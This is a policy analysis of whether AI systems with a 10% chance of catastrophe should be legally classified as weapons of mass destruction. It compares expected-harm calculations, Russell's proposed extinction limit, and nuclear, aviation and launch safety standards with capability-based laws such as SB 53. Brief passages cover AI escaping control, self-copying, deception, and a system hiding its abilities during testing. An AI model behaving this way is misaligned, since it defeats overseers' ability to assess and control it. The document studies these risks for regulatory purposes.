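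For any set of inputs, a fixed percentage matches the break-even probability at only one level of harm, and changing the inputs only moves that level. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's range for the value of a statistical life as $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which puts the break-even probability for a million deaths between 12% and 38%. If classification cost $2 trillion, the level of harm at which a 10% threshold breaks even would rise to about 7 million deaths.

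Setting H at 1.76 million deaths would not justify the 10% threshold, because the rule also covers greater harm. If one in 100 of the catastrophes it covers killed everyone, the average death toll would be about 84 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%. An expected-harm threshold would be more consistent. On the table's assumptions, the law would classify a system as a weapon of mass destruction once its expected deaths passed 176,000, whether that meant an 18% chance of a million deaths or a 0.18% chance of 100 million.

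The extinction row is the least reliable. The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay for small reductions in risk, and the EPA stresses that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Nobody has shown that it still makes sense when multiplied by 8.2 billion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a far lower loss from extinction, $487 trillion to $600 trillion. One of its methods values each life at $50,000, and the other counts all the wealth in the world, because it would be worthless with nobody left to own it. Even with these lower losses, the break-even probability is 0.4 to 0.5%, at most a twentieth of the proposed threshold.

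Governments have paid heavily to reduce risks far below 10%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. In the published version, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

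Supporters of the 10% rule have a good argument from expected harm that a system with a 10% chance of killing 100 million people needs strict control, but the same reasoning is an even better argument for a lower threshold. To defend 10% specifically, they have to rely on something else, such as the ease of agreeing on it or the severity of the WMD label. A ban on possession is drastic, so it may be sensible to reserve it for the clearest cases and use milder controls for systems below the threshold.

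### If the work moves elsewhere

The calculation above assumed that classification removes a fifth of the risk. The true share could be much smaller, because stopping one developer doesn't stop the others. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if they all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Countries face the same dilemma.

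Suppose classification stops an American system, but there is an 80% chance that a rival builds an equally dangerous one over the same period. Then e is 0.2, as in the table. If the rival is less careful and its system is 50% more likely to cause a catastrophe, e becomes 1 − (0.8 × 1.5), or −0.2. Classification now makes a catastrophe more likely, so no value of p can justify it.

Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer overtook them. They therefore want a global agreement, with export controls on chips and sanctions for countries that refuse to cooperate. A 10% rule adopted only by the United States would include none of this, so its value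 of e might be close to zero.

But classification can reduce the risk without ending a project. A developer whose system has a 12% probability of catastrophe could add safeguards until the probability fell to 8%, then continue. If the safeguards are affordable, developers have little reason to move the work abroad, and society keeps most of the benefits. This reply is strongest for misuse, where better security and customer checks can clearly help. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to Hubinger, even Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

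Even a well-meant intervention can backfire for reasons unrelated to foreign competition. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse. He says he would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem. He offers no evidence of how often such efforts backfire, but he is right that e needs its own estimate, and a regulator cannot infer it from a high p.

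### Benefits that include lives

C may be far more than half a trillion dollars if advanced AI would cure diseases. Under the table's assumptions, classifying a system with a 10% chance of killing a million people would prevent 20,000 expected deaths. If the same system would have saved 30,000 people through new medicines, the restriction would cause more deaths than it prevented, even ignoring the money. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, classification would prevent 2 million expected deaths, and the medicines would have to save more than 2 million people for the restriction to increase deaths overall.

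In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies a more dramatic version of this trade-off, in which an AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that society uses it. In the model, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk. A year of life for an average American is worth about six years' consumption today, and that ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose.

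How long society should run the AI depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, society runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which economists model with a higher coefficient of risk aversion, society stops much sooner. With a coefficient of 2, it stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it stops at 2%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, society should never turn the AI on, even with the most risk-tolerant of these preferences.

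A 10% limit is therefore too strict for some of Jones's imagined societies and too lax for others. Jones says he made up the annual risks, so his percentages don't show where a real threshold should be. His model is more useful for showing who might disagree about the threshold. People in poor countries have more to gain from higher consumption, and Jones expects them to be more willing to accept the risk than people who already live comfortably.

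In Jones's model, cautious people gain relatively little even from a singularity, where consumption becomes infinite, because their welfare has a ceiling. But he finds that large extinction risks can become acceptable even to them if AI greatly reduces mortality, because the benefit of extra years of life isn't limited by that ceiling. Someone likely to die of cancer without AI may reasonably care more about their total risk of death than about whether cancer or AI is the greater danger.

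Others argue strongly for caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who tries to maximise everyone's welfare. In one scenario, AI carries a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and may also prove impossible to correct, which would lead to doom after 50 years. The planner accepts this only if the chance that people can't correct the AI is below 1.2%. In a comment on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader complains that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues gambles that risk it.

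McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence could reduce most other risks to humanity, including those from engineered organisms, so delaying it might leave people exposed to those risks for longer. Delay reduces the total risk if AI is the largest danger and tends to increase it if the other dangers add up to more. If a system really has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the other dangers would have to be very large for delay to increase the total risk.

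Supporters of the rule have two good replies. The first is that a delay isn't a permanent loss, because developers can release a cure later, once they have made the system safe. But people who die in the meantime lose everything, and more of them die the longer the delay lasts. The second reply is that society can get many of the benefits from less dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues would leave current AI in use and exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Newport goes further and claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on the riskiest autonomous agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. He gives no figures, and the claim seems optimistic, but if he is even roughly right, C is much smaller than the companies' share prices suggest.

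### Pascal's mugging

Expected-harm arguments have a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger stops you and says that unless you hand over your wallet, he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, refusing carries an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number. Anyone who always minimizes expected harm, however small the probability, will therefore give in to any threat that is large enough.

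Critics can fairly use this against some arguments about AI. The break-even probability for extinction in the table is about one in 47,000. If L also included a trillion people who might live in the future, the probability would fall to about one in 5.7 million. Few developers could prove their software was safer than that, and the law might ban nearly everything based on a guess about distant generations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly notes that the formula doesn't provide an agreed value for humanity's future, so someone has to choose one.

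The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't work against a system that really has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. That is slightly less than the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses (12.5%), which is not hard to believe. The harm doesn't need to be astronomical either. A 10% chance of killing 100 million people is an expected 10 million deaths, without counting future generations. The 10% rule is a good defence against Pascal's mugging, since no threat, however large, can trigger it unless its probability is at least 10%.

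A critic could still doubt that the 10% is a real estimate. Axios reports that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. If people say "10%" when they mean "I have no idea", the argument is still a Pascal's mugging, with a more respectable probability attached. But the law would have to deal with this weakness in the evidence at any threshold.

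### Nine per cent and eleven per cent

Under the rule, a system with an 11% probability of catastrophe would be a weapon of mass destruction and one with a 9% probability would be an ordinary product, though no one could tell them apart by watching them work. Supporters usually reply that the law draws lines like this all the time. A person becomes an adult overnight, and a driver can break the speed limit by going one mile an hour faster. This is true, but a speeding driver gets a fine, while a developer on the wrong side of this line might go to prison.

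The break-even calculation gives a better reply to the objection against a sharp line, at least for some catastrophes. If a catastrophe would kill 1.76 million people, 10% is the right threshold. Classifying a system with an 11% probability of causing it gains society about $50 billion on balance, and leaving a 9% system alone saves about the same. Both amounts are small compared with the $500 billion cost of the restriction, so a mistake close to the line does little damage. The line does much more harm at 100 million deaths, where 10% is the wrong threshold. Classifying the 9% system would be worth about $25 trillion and classifying the 11% system about $31 trillion, but the rule would restrict only the 11% system.

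Some people will also read any threshold as permission. An opinion article in Zeteo attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The author takes this to mean that Anthropic would let a model kill or maim as many as 50 people at once. That reading of the law is unfair, since a company whose product killed 40 people could still face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. But a company could advertise a system with a 9% probability of catastrophe as officially not a weapon.

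A legislator could make the 10% threshold less abrupt by adding duties below it. Scher and colleagues do this with computing power, requiring approval and monitoring for training runs between their two limits without banning them. A law based on probability could require outside inspection at 0.1% and a licence at 1%, and keep the WMD label for 10%. A system at 9% would then already be under strict control, so crossing the 10% threshold would matter much less.

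## The case for a much lower limit

A system with a 9% probability of catastrophe would escape the 10% rule, and so would every 9% system that came after it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for repeated risks of this kind. If each new system has a probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, and developers release one every τ years, the chance that people are still in control after t years is

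> P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If developers release one system a year, each with a 9% probability of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 52% after seven years and 47% after eight. None of the eight systems would count as a weapon of mass destruction under the 10% test. If each system's probability were 1 in 10,000, that chance would take about 6,900 years to fall to 50%. This calculation assumes that every release carries the same independent risk, which is too simple, since developers may learn something from each one.

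### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, is the best-known advocate of a much stricter limit. He gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as testifying that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He added that nothing he had heard from AI executives suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low. The judge later barred him from discussing extinction at the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

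Russell has justified the figure in two ways. In the testimony he compared it with the background risk from asteroids. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for large asteroid impacts, which would make Russell's limit ten times too loose by his own standard, though the estimate depends heavily on how large the asteroid has to be. He also argued from nuclear power, telling Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if one in 10 million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter is a judgement, and a fairly lenient one given how many more people extinction would kill.

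The starting figure varies too. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) also reports Russell using one in 10 million for European reactors, but Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives one in a million. Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit range from 100,000 to 50 million times. The larger multiples seem to come from dividing a total probability, such as 10%, by an annual limit. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year (0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9), which is about a million times Russell's limit.

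Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year means 82 expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, fewer than die on American roads on a typical day. Over ten years, the risk adds up to about one in 10 million. The illustrative break-even probability for extinction was much higher, about one in 47,000, so a cost-benefit case for Russell's limit is hard to make if only people alive today count. Including a trillion future people lowered the break-even probability to one in 5.7 million, close to his ten-year figure. Russell argues from what people would accept, and people often accept far less risk from a new technology than a cost-benefit analysis would allow.

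### Compton's calculation

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who wrote the oversight paper with Engels and two other students, wants AI companies to calculate the risk themselves. His precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly supported the test only after he and his colleagues had estimated the chance and found it tiny. Engels and colleagues therefore call the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant".

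Accounts of Compton's number differ by a factor of about 90. The paper puts it at less than 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives "slightly less" than one in three million, citing an interview Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Even the higher figure is more than 3,000 times lower than 10%, so neither supports a 10% limit.

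Tegmark told The Guardian that companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about it isn't enough. He thinks a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight", the paper he co-wrote, is more cautious. It tested whether weaker language models could keep stronger ones in check in simple games, estimated success rates from about 9% to 52%, and said that a real estimate of losing control would need more realistic tests.

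The Trinity comparison works well as a moral argument, since the physicists at least tried to calculate the risk before they took it, but it is less helpful as a method. Compton's colleagues could use equations for nuclear reactions, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a system will turn on them. Even with the equations, weapons scientists made serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

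### What existing safety limits measure

Regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, but the numbers measure different things.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, which limits the added risk to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer. Engineers often use a simpler benchmark, that the chance of damage to the reactor's core should stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Core damage may hurt nobody if the containment building keeps the radiation in. Engels and colleagues write that the United States requires reactors to meet the 1 in 10,000 benchmark, but this overstates its role, because licences depend mostly on detailed rules about design and equipment. Operators estimate the chance of core damage by probabilistic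 risk assessment. They list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each would happen and how often each safety system would fail, and combine the results. How well these estimates match the record of real accidents is disputed.

For airliners, the usual standard is that each failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. To reach this rough figure, regulators started from one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, and divided the result among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. Manufacturers show compliance through tests and failure analysis, and no single fault may bring down the aircraft, however unlikely it is. The oversight paper's aviation figure of 1 in 100,000 per hour is much looser, but it probably reflects a US target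 for fatal accidents in private flying.

US commercial launch licences set an expected-harm limit. A company launching a rocket must keep the expected number of casualties among the public below 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, per launch. Its engineers model where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at each point in its flight, and how many people the debris would kill or seriously injure.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) mainly looks at the risk to individuals. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Operators of the most hazardous sites submit a written safety case, which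 inspectors examine. For large accidents, HSE's benchmark is that the chance of one killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

Putting the limits on an annual basis makes them easier to compare with a 10% chance over ten years.

| Limit | Per year | How many times higher 10% over ten years is |
|---|---|---|
| UK accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | about 52 |
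| Core damage at one US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | about 105 |
| One catastrophic failure in an airliner, if it flew nonstop | about 1 in 114,000 | about 1,200 |
| Extinction, on Russell's figure | 1 in 100 million | about 1 million |

The launch limit doesn't convert naturally to an annual rate, but a 10% chance of killing 50 people means 5 expected deaths, which is 50,000 times what a rocket company may impose on the public in one launch.

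The first row is the fairest comparison if the law defines a catastrophe as about 50 deaths, because both figures then refer to the same harm. For extinction, the closest match is HSE's limit for individuals. Each person's risk of death would equal the probability of the event, so at 1.05% a year everyone would face about 105 times the risk that HSE tolerates for the public. The individual limit works badly for catastrophes between these two sizes. A 10% chance, over ten years, of killing a million people gives the average person a risk of about 1 in 780,000 a year, only slightly above what HSE calls broadly acceptable.

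AI could do much greater harm, which is a reason to set its limit lower than the existing ones, but nobody has a convincing rule for how much lower. Applying the launch limit to extinction would allow a probability of at most one in 82 trillion, which no engineer could demonstrate for any machine.

Aviation limits also depend on repetition. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so if a manufacturer's estimate is badly wrong, accidents will eventually reveal it. An extinction estimate can't be checked that way. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on the smaller, more common disasters it also predicts. Regulators might be able to do this for criminal misuse of AI, which will produce many minor cases, but the test would reveal little about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

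The last difference is how well engineers understand the ways a machine can fail. They know what happens when a cooling pump stops. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026) summarises an online session from January 2026 in which Russell compared AI companies to an airline industry that had bred giant birds to carry passengers. The companies tell the regulator that they can't guarantee safety because they don't know how the birds work, and they admit that the birds keep eating people. An AI system also has to withstand people who deliberately search for its weaknesses, so failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to its safety.

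### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer might still report that its system's risk is below Russell's limit. The main objection to very low limits is that a regulator would have little reason to believe such a low estimate.

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

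> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing. The total is about 1,000 times what the report claimed. If a developer had submitted the report and the probabilities were annual, its system's risk would be 100 times Russell's limit instead of a tenth of it.

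Those assumptions may be generous to an AI developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Only the worst mistakes lead to retraction, and AI safety is a much younger field than biomedicine. The other assumption is even harder to defend, because if a safety argument for a powerful system failed, a regulator might reasonably fall back on something like the 1.05% a year that experts' warnings imply. The chance of a flawed argument would then have to be less than about one in a million to keep the overall risk below one in 100 million.

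Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, a few people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was wrong somewhere. It did contain a flaw. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers, one of them Tegmark, noticed this and corrected it. Their estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the mistake was harmless, but the regulator could not have known that beforehand.

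*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same complaint from a legal perspective. It cites a physicist who gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A judge could safely ignore a risk that small if the figure were right, but the chance that the figure is wrong must be vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

When an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it, though Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty could mean a risk is smaller than the report says. They also admit that their own paper may contain a mistake. But even if there were a 90% chance that regulators should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would rise to about one in 10 million.

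This problem affects the 10% rule much less. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, an estimate of 9% could rise to at most about 9.1%. This advantage of a high threshold disappears if the evidence is poor enough. If there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, an estimate of 9% rises to 11.2%, which is above the threshold.

Developers can lower the floor by making several independent arguments. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't would probably keep its electric charge, and that stable black holes dangerous enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer might argue that its system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe and, separately, that its safeguards would stop any attempt. Two independent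 arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would both fail only one time in a million, which would bring a 1.05% fallback risk down to roughly Russell's limit. But the two arguments may not be independent, because a system that hid its abilities during testing could make both fail.

### A limit nobody can meet

Russell replies that a company that can't show its product is safe shouldn't build it. According to Stellar Moments, he expects companies to say that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and that regulators therefore can't impose one. He answers that this "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations". In a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell says that developers should have to demonstrate safety "rigorously to regulators". In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared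 this requirement to a barrier across a racetrack, which a system may cross only once its developer has shown that it has the necessary safety properties.

One could object that no objective probabilities exist for AI, so a failure to produce them proves nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against launching. Officials often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a decision. This is a good answer to someone who wants no limit at all, but it is a weaker defence of a limit of one in 100 million. Experts might be able to tell a 10% risk from a 0.1% risk, but it is hard to believe that anyone can tell one in 10 million from one in 100 million. Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, told Mint that she did not expect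 "doom and gloom in the next five years", but even she has not offered anything like the proof that Russell's limit requires.

For now, a limit this low would amount to a ban on any system that might plausibly cause extinction. Some people would welcome that. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that prohibiting superintelligence is something "on which all governments should be able to agree". Whitworth reports that Russell was one of about 800 people who signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing it until someone can do so safely. Russell thinks safe superintelligence is possible, by a "long, narrow, difficult" route that companies aren't taking, so the ban could in principle be lifted. A legislator who wants a ban should probably say so openly, as Browne does, because voters can judge a ban more easily than a number that has the same effect.

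A low limit need not ban every AI system. Ord and colleagues address the objection that nobody can completely rule out the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause that, so dropping it seems no riskier than holding it. A regulator could use the same reasoning to approve a spam filter without a long proof that it is safe. General-purpose systems are harder to judge because people have described plausible ways they could cause disaster.

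The limit can also depend on the harm. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". At the January session he suggested that an AI system might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month, but he kept the limit for extinction at one in 100 million a year. A law could use HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people and set stricter limits for higher death tolls.

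### Permission to operate and the weapon label

Reactor, aviation and launch limits are acceptance limits, which determine whether something may operate, while the 10% rule is a classification test that determines whether something is legally a weapon. The owner of a reactor that fails its safety review has to fix it or shut it down, but the reactor isn't reclassified as a weapon, and nobody goes to prison merely for having built it.

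The burden of proof also differs. Under an acceptance limit, the company has to show that its system is safe, and it fails if the evidence is poor. When a classification leads to criminal charges, prosecutors normally have to prove that the system met the definition, so poor evidence helps the defendant. Lowering the WMD threshold to one in 100 million without changing the burden of proof might achieve very little, because prosecutors would struggle to prove such a small probability too. If the law instead presumed that a system was a WMD until its developer proved otherwise, a company could be convicted because its scientists were uncertain about the risk.

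A very low classification threshold would also cover things that nobody thinks of as weapons. An airliner that just met the standard of one in a billion per flight hour for a single catastrophic failure, and flew 3,000 hours a year, would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance each year of crashing from that failure. That is about 300 times a threshold of one in 100 million a year, so a similar rule for aircraft, with H set at 50 deaths, would classify the airliner as a weapon of mass destruction. Russell's figure is for extinction, so he isn't committed to this result, but a legislator could not simply replace the 10% with his number and leave H at 50.

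The argument that 10% is far too permissive is much stronger for a limit on acceptable risk than for a test of which systems count as weapons. A legislature could set a strict operating limit below the 10% threshold, much as US policy on nuclear-powered spacecraft requires more senior approval for riskier launches. A company that exceeded the limit would have to stop, but its staff would not face prosecution for possessing a WMD unless the government could also prove the 10% probability.

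## The case for defining dangerous AI by capability and purpose instead

Whether the threshold is 10% or one in 100 million, somebody has to estimate a probability before a court can apply it. Supporters of a third approach want legal categories to rest on facts that an inspector can check before anyone gets hurt, such as what a system can do in a test, what its developer built it for and who has access to it. Prosecutors could then rely on test results and company records instead of having to persuade a jury to believe one forecaster over another.

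### Knowing in advance

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law should prohibit specific abilities that make human extinction possible. Some campaigners would instead ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, by defining it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a ban has to work before the harm happens, because extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The post's illustrative examples of abilities to prohibit are an AI system copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and engaging in systematic deception.

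This objection only partly applies to the 10% rule. A system can have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe today, so the rule could apply before any catastrophe happens. But a company deciding whether to start a training run couldn't tell if the resulting system would be illegal. It would have to commission a forecast and hope that a court later agreed with it. An honest company that estimated 6% could face prosecution because the government's expert estimated 12%, even though criminal law normally requires fair warning of what is forbidden.

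The lawyer also wants strict liability, under which a company is responsible even if it took care and meant no harm. European companies can already face fines for poor data security before anyone has stolen any data. Strict liability is harsh even when it depends on a measurable fact, but a careful company can avoid it by measuring. A test based on a disputed probability would punish companies that happened to choose the wrong forecaster.

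The post takes nuclear arms control as its model. It cites 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and describes these as limits in treaties that ban dangerous precursors. That isn't quite right, because countries lawfully hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg and 25 kg figures to plan inspections, because it can't rule out someone making a bomb from roughly those amounts. But the comparison still helps the lawyer's case. Physicists worked out how much material a bomb needs, and inspectors can weigh it. Nobody has yet found a quantity for AI that is as easy to measure and as closely tied to the danger.

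A precise line also lets companies know how close they can get to it. The lawyer compares this to multinationals that avoid as much tax as they can without committing evasion, and warns that society can't tolerate a ban that is "80% avoided". Vague wording might keep cautious companies further from the line, but it would do much less to stop a company with a good legal department and a product worth billions.

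### The general purpose criterion

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons deal with a similar problem, because many of the substances they cover have peaceful uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. A sensible treaty has to ban chlorine weapons while allowing chlorine's peaceful uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The exemption holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful use. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose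 criterion.

The test allows a waterworks to keep several tonnes of chlorine but prohibits a militia from packing the same chlorine into bombs. The requirement that types and quantities fit the stated purpose matters because people lie about their intentions. If a private laboratory says it is studying antidotes but has a tonne of nerve agent, an inspector doesn't need to establish what the director intends, because the quantity is far more than that research requires.

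A legislature could ban AI systems with specified dangerous abilities unless the owner has a permitted purpose and the safeguards and access fit that purpose. A vaccine company could then keep a model capable of designing pathogens on a secure server for 20 vetted scientists. Putting the weights on a public website would violate the ban, because that access would not fit the purpose of vaccine research. Nobody would need to estimate the probability of an attack in either case.

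The criterion doesn't fit AI perfectly. The size of a nerve agent stockpile is some evidence of its owner's plans, but the number of copies of a model's weights isn't, because weights are so easy to copy. Regulators would have to look at numbers of users, computing power and security instead. A general-purpose assistant is also hard to judge by its purpose, since its developer intends it for nearly every use, and nearly all of those uses are harmless. Loss of control is even harder to judge this way, because it doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

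The biological convention also shows that a good definition isn't enough. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

### Current laws and bills

Legislators have mostly avoided percentages. The table shows the words that trigger each law or proposal and the toughest consequence it provides for.

| Law or proposal | Operative words | Toughest consequence | Status |
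|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "foreseeable and material risk" | Fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "high-impact capabilities" | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Duties began in August 2025 |
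| FRONTIER Act | "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspension of the model, and criminal penalties for wilful violations | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Suspension by a federal judge | Draft circulating in October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | 20 years in prison | Unveiled in September 2026 |

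California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to New York Law Journal (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) treats a risk as catastrophic only if the model could "materially contribute" to the harm in a single incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This makes it clearer than the 10% rule does what counts as "causing" a catastrophe, since it plainly includes a model that helps a terrorist.

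SB 53 doesn't prohibit any model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then follow it. The law relies on facts anyone can check when it defines its scope, which is limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When the state reviews which developers are covered, it has to consider whether they can tell before training that they will be, and whether outsiders can verify it. The lawyer on LessWrong would approve of these criteria if they determined which models are dangerous, but they only determine who has to file reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's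 suspicions.

New York originally planned a higher minimum, a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which matched some key definitions to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses "catastrophic risk" and defines it with California's phrase, "foreseeable and material risk".

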